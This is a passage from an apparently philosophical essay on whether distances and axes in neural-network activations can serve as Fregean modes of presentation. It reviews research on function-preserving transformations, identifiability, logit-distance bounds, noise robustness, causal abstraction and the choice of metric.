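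Most current language models restrict this freedom with *rotary position codes*. These pair up the coordinates of queries and keys into planes and turn each plane at its own speed, by an angle that depends on the word's position. The product of a query and a key then depends on how far apart their words are. A change to the keys preserves the products at every separation only if applying it before the turns gives the same result as applying it after them. Yao and colleagues show that, provided all the speeds differ, the only changes left are separate rotations and rescalings of each plane. The stretch in the H, P, M example would be impossible if the two coordinates belonged to one plane, but still allowed if they belonged to different planes. Rotary codes therefore make the group much smaller, but the remaining changes can still alter distances and angles between whole keys.

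| Reading point | Changes the weights can absorb | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU units | renumbering, and a positive rescaling of each unit | the set of axes, and which units are at zero |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm | rotations | distances and angles |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm | rotations that fix the all-ones direction | distances, angles and each activation's average |
| Queries and keys | any invertible linear map of the keys, with the matching change to the queries | products of queries with keys |
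| Queries and keys, rotary codes | a separate rotation and rescaling of each plane | those products, the planes, and angles within a plane |

No single group in the earlier list of transformations fits every row. The transformations that leave behaviour unchanged preserve the axes but not distances at ReLU units, and distances but not the axes in the residual stream. A theory that locates sense in the distances between activations is therefore much easier to defend if it measures them in the residual stream than in hidden units or keys. This argument can't rule out that residual-stream distances carry sense, but it doesn't show that they do.

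Whether a change preserves the function also depends on everything that reads the activation. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory on long texts by deleting stored keys according to the cosines between them. Two versions of a model with the same outputs could delete different words once someone attaches KeyDiff. The cosines had no effect on the original model, but they affect the combined system, because the deletion rule reads them. (Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works well. Their complaint is about using these cosines to explain what attention computes.)

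The table also leaves out some function-preserving changes. Armenta describes two ReLU networks that each have one input, two hidden units and one output. In one network, the products of the weights along each path from input to output are 1 and 2, and in the other they are 1.5 and 1.5. Both networks turn a positive input x into 3x, but no renumbering or rescaling turns one into the other, since neither operation changes these products. A claim about the function alone, and not about how a network computes it, therefore has to allow for changes beyond those in the table.

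### How much do the measurements change?

Algebra shows that distances between activations can change while behaviour doesn't, but not by how much in a real network. Cain measured this for two small image classifiers.

The first was a two-layer network trained on pictures of handwritten digits. Cain applied an invertible matrix to its hidden activations and the inverse to its classifier. All the predictions stayed the same, and no output score changed by more than about 0.000015. But the cosine between two activations changed by 0.1328 on average. Cain also listed each activation's ten nearest neighbours by cosine before and after the change. The two lists had an average Jaccard overlap (the number of items in both lists divided by the number in either) of 0.7209.

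Two lists of ten neighbours with a Jaccard overlap of 0.72 share between eight and nine items, so about 16% of the neighbours changed. Cain misreads the measure and puts the figure at roughly 28%. Even 16% is a substantial change for a network that behaves exactly as before.

The second network was a small convolutional network trained to sort photographs into the ten categories of the CIFAR-10 dataset, with 68% accuracy. Here the cosines changed by only 0.0501 on average, but the overlap of neighbours was almost the same, at 0.7228. Cain then varied the strength of the transformation, measured by its *condition number*, the largest stretch in any direction divided by the smallest. At 1 the transformation is a rotation and nothing changes. At 20, about 37% of activations had a different nearest neighbour. (The condition number in the H, P, M example is 4.)

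These numbers depend heavily on the matrices Cain chose. Cain also inserted them at a single hidden layer and left open how normalisation and residual connections would affect the results. Both matter a great deal, because a transformer with RMSNorm can't absorb such a stretch in its residual stream.

Armenta tested a transformation that existing weights can absorb on three much larger image classifiers (ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet). Armenta made 50 versions of each network by multiplying each unit by a random factor between 0 and 2 and adjusting the other weights to compensate. For each version, Armenta recorded the activations just before the final layer for 25,000 images and compared them with the original activations using nine standard measures. One measure returned no usable value. Another, which compares the networks' outputs, showed almost no difference, as expected.

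None of the measures that compared activations gave the score for a perfect match:

- Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the inner products among activations, averaged between 0.90 and 0.94 for the three networks, where 1 is a perfect match.
- Representational similarity analysis, which here compared the rank order of the distances, gave 0.84 for ResNet-152, 0.91 for DenseNet-121 and 0.96 for GoogLeNet.
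- Procrustes distance, which measures the mismatch left after the best possible rotation, came to between 23% and 30% of its maximum.

The second of these is the most relevant to state-space semantics, since it is close to the method that Laakso and Cottrell used on their colour networks. Someone who required a correlation of 0.9 for sameness of content would have to say that ResNet-152 differs in content from a copy of itself with rescaled units. That seems like a good reason to reject the criterion at this reading point. It also affects how to interpret some of the correlations in the colour experiments, because two networks with a correlation of 0.8 or 0.9 could in principle match exactly up to rescaling.

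CKA still gave the rescaled copies much higher scores than other pairs. Two different architectures scored between 0.36 and 0.54, and a trained network compared with an untrained one scored below 0.06. Armenta also points out that two measures outside the panel, raw canonical correlation analysis and a weighted version of it, would have given an exact match, because they are invariant to every invertible linear map, a much broader class of changes than rescaling.

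Armenta also proves, in the opposite direction, that small changes to the weights can leave every hidden activation and the output for an input exactly the same while changing how the network treats nearby inputs. The toy network roughly illustrates this. If we replace its readout (1, 1) with (5, 1), Phosphorus stays at (0, 3) and its output is still 3, but the output for Mars rises from 2 to 10. So an activation alone doesn't determine what the network would do with similar inputs, and a theory of sense meant to explain inference needs to include the readout as well as the activations.

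### Rotating a language model

Karasan studied the residual streams of five small language models, where rotations are the only available changes that leave the network's behaviour unchanged. The results concern a measurement that depends on the axes. They can't be evidence against distance as a measure, because rotations preserve every distance.

The measurement, called parallel analysis, estimates how many directions in a set of activations vary more than chance would explain. It first finds the directions of greatest variance. It then separately shuffles each unit's values among the words in the text, which destroys any correlation between units. A direction counts only if its variance exceeds what this shuffling usually produces.

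The shuffled baseline depends on the axes. Suppose all the activations lie along a line. If the line runs along one unit's axis, shuffling that unit only reorders the same values, so the variance stays the same and the method counts no directions. If we rotate the line so that three units share the variation, the activations keep the same shape, but shuffling removes the correlations between the units, and given enough words the method counts one direction. Karasan proves that a rotation can change the count in this way even within the smaller group of rotations that LayerNorm allows.

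To see whether this matters in practice, Karasan used the method in a system that judges whether a text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The texts came from company filings, research papers and a set of questions that require several documents. The system scored each text by how much of the answer's activations lay along the directions that parallel analysis had selected, then applied a fixed threshold. Karasan tested five rotations of each of the five models on all three kinds of text, making 75 comparisons, and checked that the rotated models produced the same words as the originals.

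In the median comparison, the number of selected directions changed for 79% of texts and the system's decision changed for 26%, even though the number usually changed by only about two out of nearly forty. When Karasan repeated the shuffling with new random numbers but without rotating the model, none of 1,200 decisions changed, so chance in the shuffling doesn't explain the effect. In another check, which only centred the activations before counting, 1,141 of 1,200 counts changed after a rotation, although the variances of the activations themselves were identical. Two alternative scores built from inner products between activations changed by less than one ten-millionth and were about as good at telling the texts apart.

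This makes the individual coordinates of the residual stream a poor place to look for content in a theory of sense. A rotated model would have different values for every coordinate but produce exactly the same output about Venus.

### Do the neuron axes mean anything?

Renumbering the hidden units inside a transformer's layers, and sometimes rescaling them, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged if the weights are adjusted to match. Adjusting the weights can't in general compensate for a rotation that mixes several neurons. The architecture therefore singles out the neuron axes, but this doesn't show that they mean anything, since training could still spread each concept over hundreds of neurons.

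Single neurons often respond to things that seem unrelated. Many interpretability researchers explained this by saying that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this view in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. One famous neuron in an image model responds to both animal faces and the fronts of cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed things, because it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

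Cammarata's main evidence from a recent language model is an audit of Qwen3-32B, in which each neuron's positive and negative activations are treated separately, as "poles". The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes the estimate that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds that about 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary. In an older model, GPT-2 XL, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, whereas in 2023 Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. thezvi warns that the old and new percentages don't measure the same thing.

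How impressive this is depends on what counts as one job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata defines it too loosely and that several of the examples still combine unrelated meanings. This is a reasonable worry, because a loose enough description can make almost any set of inputs look unified. One neuron in the essay responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself", and it isn't obvious whether that is one job or two. Also, readable neurons are evidence that the neuron axes are special only if arbitrary directions in the same space are harder to read.

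Other evidence avoids some of these problems. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, which learn a new set of directions so that only a few are active at a time. They found that neurons give an equally sparse description, and they used single neurons to trace the causes of a model's behaviour. Sparsity is a useful test because most rotations destroy it. If only one neuron is active, rotating the space usually spreads its activity over many axes.

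These findings make it fairly likely that many neuron axes have a meaning of their own. But this doesn't help a theory based on distance, because each unit in the H, P, M example could have a clear meaning and keep it after the stretch, and the nearest neighbour of "Hesperus" would still change. The findings fit a different theory, in which a mode of presentation depends on which neurons are active. If a neuron for evenings were active for "Hesperus" and one for mornings were active for "Phosphorus", that difference would remain after any renumbering or rescaling of the neurons.

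### Training returns one set of weights

A defender of distance can object that these alternative versions of the network are hypothetical. Training produces one set of weights, and the distances between that network's activations are as much a fact about it as its outputs are. Why should it matter that a network nobody trained would behave the same way?

Yao and colleagues accept the premise. They hold that a property that varies between versions of the same function belongs to a particular set of weights and the procedure that produced it. Researchers may report such a property, but they have to show that it is stable across random seeds and training runs before attributing it to anything more general.

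The objection faces a further difficulty when applied to sense. A mode of presentation is supposed to explain what a thinker believes, doubts and infers. Two versions of one function respond identically to every input, so if one can accept that Hesperus is bright while doubting that Phosphorus is, the other can too. If the two networks compute the function by different steps, it is reasonable to reply that this difference matters to how they think. The reply is much less convincing if they differ only by a rescaling. They then take the same steps on different scales, because every unit has a counterpart that is active for the same inputs and contributes exactly as much to the next layer.

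The objection is stronger if the network keeps learning. Suppose the toy network makes an error e on some input h, and we correct its readout W by one step of ordinary gradient descent. The step changes W in proportion to h, so the output for that input moves by ηe‖h‖², where η is the step size. Stretching reduces ‖h‖² from 9 to 2.25 for Phosphorus and raises it from 4 to 16 for Mars, so the stretched version learns more slowly about Phosphorus and more quickly about Mars. The same step also changes the output for any other input g, by ηe times the inner product of h and g. So lengths and angles that don't affect a network's current behaviour can affect what it learns next, and how much training on one planet changes its output for another.

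This gives the geometry a causal role, though perhaps not the role of a sense. Frege's constraint concerns what a rational thinker can believe and doubt at one time, and that is the same in both versions. Anything a language model learns from its prompt is also the same in both, because the prompt is part of the input. The two versions behave differently only after someone changes the weights.

It also means that training affects networks differently even when they compute the same function. If equivalent networks learn at different rates, training may well end at some of them far more often than at others, and trained networks could then share a geometry that the architecture doesn't require. The three experiments can't settle this, because Cain, Karasan and Armenta each transformed networks that were already trained and didn't measure how much separate training runs differ.

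## How far do data and training fix a representation?

In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine it. A network's weights almost never are, because renumbering the hidden units changes the weights but not the outputs. Researchers therefore study activations instead, and try to identify them only up to a group of transformations. They ask which transformations can relate the activations of two models that give the same output probabilities for every input.

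This applies even when the two models have different numbers of layers and come from unrelated training runs, not only when one is a rescaled or rotated copy of the other.

A theorem of this kind shows that equal outputs don't guarantee equal distances, but distances may still carry content. Something outside the theorem's assumptions, such as the way the network learned, may fix the distances, and some later process may use them.

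### Equal probabilities and the last layer

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved the basic result for models that choose from a list of outputs, such as possible next words. Let f(x) be the last layer's activation for input x, a list of M numbers, and let g(y) be the readout weights for output y. The model's score for y, called a *logit*, is f(x)·g(y), and the probabilities are

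$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities. Take two outputs a and b and divide the probability of one by that of the other. The sums cancel, and taking logarithms gives

$$\big(g(a)-g(b)\big)\cdot f(x)=\big(g'(a)-g'(b)\big)\cdot f'(x)$$

So the two models have equal logit differences. Now choose M pairs of outputs. Let the columns of a matrix L be the differences g(a) − g(b) for these pairs, and build L′ from the second model in the same way. Then LᵀF = L′ᵀF′, where F and F′ stand for f(x) and f′(x). If L and L′ are invertible,

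$$f(x)=A\,f'(x),\qquad A=(L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top$$

A doesn't depend on x, so one invertible linear transformation relates the two models' activations for all inputs.

The assumption that L and L′ are invertible is the *diversity condition*. It requires the readout weights to differ in M independent directions. K outputs give at most K − 1 independent differences, so K must be at least M + 1. The language model GPT-2 easily meets this requirement, with about 50,000 possible outputs and at most 1,600 dimensions. An image classifier with ten categories and 512 units in its last layer fails the condition. Its readout depends on at most nine directions, so activations can vary in the other 503 in any way, linear or not, without changing the output probabilities.

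The H, P, M example shows that one output may not determine an activation's position. If that output is a logit difference, the readout (1, 1) gives 3 for Phosphorus at (0, 3), but it would also give 3 at (3, 0) or anywhere else on the line between them. A second readout (1, −1) gives −3 at (0, 3) and a different value everywhere else on that line, so the two readouts together determine the position. *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (Chen, Horwood and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for networks that predict quantities. If a layer of d dimensions serves d tasks with linearly independent readout weights, networks that make the same predictions have the same activations in that layer up to a linear map.

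Even when the diversity condition holds, two models with equal probabilities can still differ by the stretch that changed the nearest neighbour of "Hesperus" from "Mars" to "Phosphorus". They must agree on straight lines and midpoints, but may disagree on neighbours. Normalisation can rule out such a stretch. If both models end with RMSNorm, all their normalised activations have the same length, and when the activations are varied enough, the only linear maps that can relate them are rotations. Models with exactly equal probabilities would then also agree on distances, at least just after normalisation and before any learned rescaling.

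Roeder and colleagues compared four public versions of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. Across the models, last-layer activations were much closer to linearly related than activations from three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer. It isn't a strict test, because the four models differ in size and don't give equal probabilities.

### A twist that no data can detect

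Models that learn without labels have much more freedom. Suppose a model generates images from two hidden quantities whose values form a round Gaussian cloud. In such a cloud, every angle around the centre is equally likely at every radius r. Now turn each point about the centre by an angle that depends on its radius:

$$\theta(r)=90^\circ\times r^2$$

The twist turns all points at a given radius by the same amount and leaves their radius unchanged, so every angle at that radius is still equally likely. The twisted cloud therefore has the same distribution as the original. If the network untwists the points before drawing the images, it produces the same images with the same frequencies, so we cannot distinguish the two versions however much data we have.

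The geometry does change. The points (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) turn by 90, 360 and 810 degrees, which takes them to (0, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 3). The middle point no longer lies between the other two. The first and third points are still 2 apart, but they were the farthest pair and are now the nearest, because the other two distances have grown from 1 each to about 2.24 and 3.61.

*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) describes such radius-dependent rotations for round distributions in general. *Kinks vs. Smoothness* (2026) gives the standard method for other distributions, which is to transform each hidden quantity so that its distribution is Gaussian, rotate, and then reverse the transformation. According to *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023), Darmois showed in 1952 that the general problem has no unique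 solution.

Curvature may still have content. The twisted and untwisted models generate the same images overall, but moving in a straight line between two hidden points produces different intermediate images in each. A theory of sense could treat that as a difference in how the models present things, even though the data never favour one model over the other.

### Which assumptions shrink the freedom

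The oldest way to make data determine a representation is to assume that the data are a linear mixture of independent hidden sources. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) sets out the classical result that the data then determine non-Gaussian sources up to their order, scale and offset. If the sources are Gaussian with equal variance, the data also leave their rotation undetermined.

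Recovering the sources from a curved mixture requires stronger assumptions. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points to results that use an extra observed variable, such as a time stamp or class label, and assume that the sources are independent once that variable is known. *Kinks vs. Smoothness* instead assumes an extremely smooth mixture and sources whose distribution has a sharp corner, and shows that its result needs both assumptions. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) uses sparsity conditions to rule out all the bend-and-rotate alternatives except those that reorder the sources or change each one separately. Chen and colleagues assume that the hidden factors causing the target vary from task to task, which narrows the possible transformations from linear maps to reordering and rescaling.

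| Assumptions | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Independent sources, any smooth mixture | curved changes, including twists |
| Equal probabilities, linear readout, diversity condition | an invertible linear map |
| The same, with RMSNorm and varied activations | a rotation |
| Linear mixture of Gaussian sources with equal variance | a rotation of the sources |
| Linear mixture of non-Gaussian sources | order, scale and shift of the sources |
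| Many tasks with different causal factors | order and scale of the factors |

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when a classifier recovers the hidden variables behind its data. They assume that the labels depend on the hidden variables z through a softmax of linear scores, and that only n′ independent combinations of those variables affect the labels. If the layer has at least n′ units, the best possible activation is

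$$h(z)=Az+\nu(z)$$

where the readout ignores ν(z) completely. The part that affects classification is linear in the hidden variables, while ν can be anything. With fewer than n′ units, the best activation is generally a curved function of the hidden variables.

Their simulations, which used n′ = 8 and 2 to 10 units, show this change. Curved encoders did better than linear ones with fewer than eight units, and both kinds came close to a perfect fit with eight or more.

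Zhou and Klindt also prove that each unit encodes exactly one hidden variable if there are as many units as variables, activations can't be negative and training favours small activations. The proof makes further assumptions about the data, including that the hidden variables are non-negative. When Zhou and Klindt dropped that assumption, the units aligned much less well with the variables. They also predicted that neurons with a clear meaning would have closer counterparts in other systems. This held in vision models and, more weakly, in language models. In a comparison of two macaques' brains, the correlations were positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.10 and 0.31).

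*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *structural* identifiability, which concerns a model's agreement with the hidden variables, from *statistical* identifiability, which concerns agreement between models. Language probably depends on more hidden variables than a model has dimensions, so a language model may represent them in a curved way. But two such models that assign equal probabilities would still have linearly related representations if they met the diversity condition. A shared mode of presentation seems to need only the statistical kind of agreement, since two people can share a misleading way of thinking about Venus.

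### Nearly equal outputs

Separately trained models never assign exactly the same probabilities. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighted by one model's probabilities. Differences on outputs to which that model assigns very low probability therefore add little to the divergence.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence without their activations being close to linearly related. In the paper's construction, each output has a readout vector of length ρ, and the activations for that output cluster around the vector's direction. A second model reassigns the vectors among the outputs and moves the clusters with them. Both models still give the highest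 probability to the same outputs, and that probability approaches 1 as ρ grows, so the divergence goes to zero. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two sets of activations perfectly, never rose above 0.001.

This doesn't contradict Roeder and colleagues, because the models still assign different probabilities to unlikely outputs. Both might give "truck" a probability close to 1 for the same photograph, while one ranks "ship" second and the other ranks "horse" second.

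Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with only two units in the last layer. In one, the truck cluster lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other it lay between the cars and the horses. The classifiers had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18) but a canonical correlation of just 0.55. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their predicted probabilities were not close even though they performed about equally well. Fitting ten clusters into two dimensions probably also makes such rearrangements more likely. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar activations.

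I expect the shuffled clusters to matter more than the stretch for a theory of sense, because shuffling changes the models' second choices, while no output could reveal the stretch. Two models that classify a photograph the same way but differ on what else it most resembles look rather like two thinkers with one referent and different modes of presentation. The training loss hardly penalises this difference, but that is no reason to deny that the difference has content.

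Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a measure that gives unlikely outputs equal weight. They subtract each model's average logit, then take the squared differences between the two models' logits, add them up over outputs and average over inputs. If d² is the result, the canonical correlation is at least

$$1-\frac{d^2}{m\,\mu_m}$$

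where m is the number of dimensions and μₘ is the variance of the logits along the weakest of the m directions in which they vary. Small logit differences therefore do guarantee nearly linearly related activations, provided that no direction is too weak.

A small KL divergence guarantees a small d only if every output has at least some minimum probability τ. In that case, d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 50,000 possible outputs, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is too loose to be useful in practice.

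They also tested what happens when one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. The images showed 33 kinds of bird, each with one of 33 attributes, such as a crest of a certain colour. All the students learned from the teacher's outputs, some by minimising the KL divergence and others by minimising the differences between logits.

| Network | Accuracy on bird type | Accuracy of a linear readout of the attribute | Canonical correlation with teacher |
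|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing would find the attribute about 3% of the time. The KL students named the birds as well as the teacher did, but a linear readout could recover almost nothing about the attributes. A network can clearly represent the colour of a bird's crest, so a training objective can leave some content undetermined. But the test used only linear readouts, so the KL students may have kept some of this information in a nonlinear form. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tried the method on language models.

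### Earlier layers and separate training runs

The results so far concern the last layer. Nelson and colleagues extend them to earlier layers by assuming that the rest of the network roughly preserves distances. Let f be the part of a network up to some layer and g the part after it. If two networks have the same outputs, then g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)), and so

$$f(x)=g^{-1}\big(g'(f'(x))\big)$$

If g and g′ preserve all distances, the combined map from f′(x) to f(x) is also an isometry. If they stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the combined map is close to an isometry, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). For a distortion of 1% (L = 0.01), √(2L + L²) is already about 0.14.

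This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that later layers preserve distances. If they do, the earlier layer must have the same geometry as the outputs. The assumption fails wherever a later layer discards a difference between two activations. Nelson and colleagues say that it is hard to test directly, but in small image networks where they could control the distortion, they found that less distortion made separate training runs agree more closely.

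Separately trained models were also aligned using the best transformation of each kind. The remaining error was measured as the average distance between matching activations, divided by the diameter of the activation space.

| Pair of models | Renumbering | Rotation, shift and scaling | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, a small language model | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

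The best linear map always fits at least as well as the best rotation with scaling, but here its fit was only slightly better. This suggests that separate runs share more of their geometry than the linear theorem guarantees. Neither fit is exact, however, and an error of 0.13 may be substantial compared with the distance between neighbours, because a few outlying activations can make the diameter very large.

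### Robustness to noise

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study why training would favour one geometry over another that gives the same outputs. They use networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, for which they can describe every solution exactly. Such a network can solve its task with almost any arrangement of hidden activations. In one example, where a network learned the positions of items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that arranged the items' activations in the shape of an elephant.

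Performance on new data doesn't rule out the elephant, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs. Robustness to noise in the weights does. Random errors in the readout weights do more damage when activations are large, and random errors in the incoming weights do more damage when readout weights are large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error depends on

$$\lVert H\rVert^2+\lVert W\rVert^2$$

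the sum of all the squared activations plus the sum of all the squared readout weights. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions with the smallest total differ only by rotations and reflections, so they agree on every distance.

If H, P and M belonged to a linear network of this kind, the total would be 15 before the stretch and 22.5 after it, so the stretched version would be more fragile. The total reaches its minimum of about 7.2 only when all three activations lie on a single line, spaced in proportion to their outputs of 0, 3 and 2. The most robust solution therefore keeps only the differences needed to produce the outputs. If a task required the same outputs for "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", their activations would coincide in that solution.

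Many training methods keep the weights small, which also determines the geometry up to a rotation, but in general it's a different geometry. So training can reliably produce a geometry that still depends on which kind of robustness or economy the training favours, which means that reliability alone doesn't make a geometry part of the content.

Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits. They rearranged its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its classification of any training image. Networks that were rescaled or given useless extra units were also more sensitive to noise in the weights than the originals. But the proof covers only linear networks, and it concerns which solutions are robust, not which ones training reaches.

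### Maps that can match anything

A theory of sense could avoid these problems by ignoring distances and straight lines and counting only what survives every reversible change of coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show a drawback of this approach in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They study *causal abstraction*, a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. A researcher chooses a reversible map to rewrite the activations in new coordinates, and assigns some of those coordinates to a variable in the algorithm. The researcher then copies the values of those coordinates from one input's activation into another's, maps the result back, and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

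Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, a suitable map exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- Every layer gives different activations to different inputs.
- Every layer has some activation that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
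- The network solves the task.

The proof shows only that the map exists, and finding it could require complete knowledge of the network. So Sutter and colleagues trained maps on real models. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one internal variable for the order of the names. With a flexible curved map, the algorithm matched Pythia language models almost perfectly, even models with random weights that couldn't do the task. With linear maps, the match was close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

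If a mode of presentation were anything a researcher could find with some reversible map, we would have as much reason to attribute one to a network with random weights as to a trained network. This is a strong reason not to let researchers choose any map they like after seeing the network. Curved structure may still carry content, because a network's own later layers are nonlinear and can respond to it.

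Simpler maps did distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. As the largest Pythia model in the experiment learned, maps with only one or two nonlinear layers also began to match it to the algorithm. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. A theory on which sense is preserved under nonlinear transformations needs a limit on that complexity. A good match between network and algorithm can't be used to set the limit, because a flexible enough map will produce one even for an untrained network.

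## Is any distance between activations privileged?

One can limit the permitted maps to those that preserve a chosen distance between activations. This helps only if something about the network, rather than a researcher's convention, determines the distance.

Euclidean distance is one of many. If v is the arrow from one activation to another, a more general distance gives it the squared length

$$\lVert v\rVert_G^2=v^\top G\,v$$

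where G is a symmetric matrix that gives every arrow except the zero arrow a positive length. Euclidean distance is the case G = I, the identity matrix. Each diagonal entry of G sets how much a difference on one unit counts, and the other entries set how differences on two units combine. For a layer with d units, G contains d(d + 1)/2 independent numbers, or about 8.4 million if d is 4,096.

If the coordinates change, G has to change with them. An invertible matrix D turns v into Dv, so lengths stay the same only if $(Dv)^\top G'(Dv)=v^\top Gv$ for every v. This gives

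$$G'=(D^{-1})^\top G\,D^{-1}$$

In the H, P, M example, D = diag(2, ½), so G = I becomes G′ = diag(¼, 4). After the stretch, the arrow from H to M is (4, 0), and its squared length under G′ is ¼ × 16 = 4. The arrow from H to P is (0, 1.5), and its squared length is 4 × 2.25 = 9. The distances are again 2 and 3, so "Mars" is still the nearest neighbour of "Hesperus".

So the stretch need not change any distance. But someone who started with the stretched network could use G = I there, which Cain shows is equivalent to using G = DᵀD in the original coordinates. Here DᵀD = diag(4, ¼), which makes "Phosphorus" the nearest neighbour in both versions. Every permissible G has the form DᵀD for some D, so each gives the Euclidean distance for some rewritten set of activations. The transformation rule lets us convert a distance from one version to another, but we still need a reason to choose the distance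 we start with.

If a network can absorb every invertible linear map of its activations, no fixed matrix G can define a usable distance, as Yao and colleagues proved for keys. Doubling all the activations multiplies v'Gv by four, so only the zero matrix gives the same value before and after. G must therefore be computed from the data, the weights or the outputs, using a method that gives matching distances in every equivalent version of the network. Several methods do this, but their distances differ from one method to another.

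### Euclidean distance and cosine

Always using the Euclidean metric, G = I, fails for hidden units and keys, where the weights can compensate for a stretch. G = I works in the residual stream of a network with RMSNorm, because rotations leave I unchanged. RMSNorm computes the Euclidean length of each activation, but a network can use that length without using the distance between two activations.

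Cosine depends on G in the same way, because it is an inner product divided by two lengths. In the original coordinates, the point (1, 1) is at 45 degrees to both P and M. The stretch moves it to (2, ½), which is about 14 degrees from M and 76 degrees from P. (H is at the origin, so it has no cosine with anything.)

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, drew attention to this problem in linear recommender systems, which predict what a user will choose from the inner product of a list of numbers for the user and another for the item. If training penalizes large numbers only in the product of the user and item tables, the dimensions can be rescaled freely without changing any prediction. In an extreme case, rescaling can make the cosine between any two different items zero. If training penalizes large numbers in each table separately,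 the solution is unique up to rotation, which leaves the cosines unchanged.

Steck and colleagues leave open whether the second penalty's cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning, and they cite earlier work in which the first penalty gave better predictions on new data. Engineers usually choose a penalty for its effect on predictions, so the resulting cosines could be stable and still have little to do with meaning.

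The way networks learn provides a better defence of Euclidean distance. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) observe that Euclidean geometry often reflects meaning reasonably well, although the training objective doesn't single it out. In their simplified model of language, a text settles some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open, and the next word settles them all. They prove that if the activations are held fixed and the loss is simplified, gradient descent makes the readout differences for one concept point in the same direction. The step from "king" to "queen" then runs parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". They also argue that gradient descent can make independent concepts nearly perpendicular under the ordinary inner product.

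Gradient descent has this effect because, in such problems, it approaches the boundary with the widest Euclidean margin. Euclidean distance is therefore connected to how the network was trained, but that connection depends on the training algorithm. Many language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, so a result about gradient descent may not apply to them.

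### Whitening by the data

A second recipe sets G = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations over some set of inputs. A difference then counts for more in a direction where the activations vary little. This is called *whitening*, because it is the same as changing coordinates so that the activations vary equally in every direction and then using Euclidean distance. A change of coordinates D turns Σ into DΣDᵀ, so Σ⁻¹ changes as the transformation rule requires.

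For H, P and M alone, the result is disappointing:

$$\Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&0.67\end{pmatrix}$$

After whitening, all three distances are about 2.45. They would also be equal for any three points in a plane that don't lie on one line, and for any d + 1 points in general position in d dimensions. Whitening so few points therefore removes all the information about which ones are close.

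With more inputs, the distances differ but depend on which inputs we include. Suppose the network puts "Jupiter" at (4, 0) and "Saturn" at (0, 6).

| Inputs used to compute Σ | Distance from H to M | Distance from H to P |
|---|---|---|
| H, P, M | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| H, P, M and "Jupiter" | 1.41 | 2.71 |
| H, P, M and "Saturn" | 2.71 | 1.41 |

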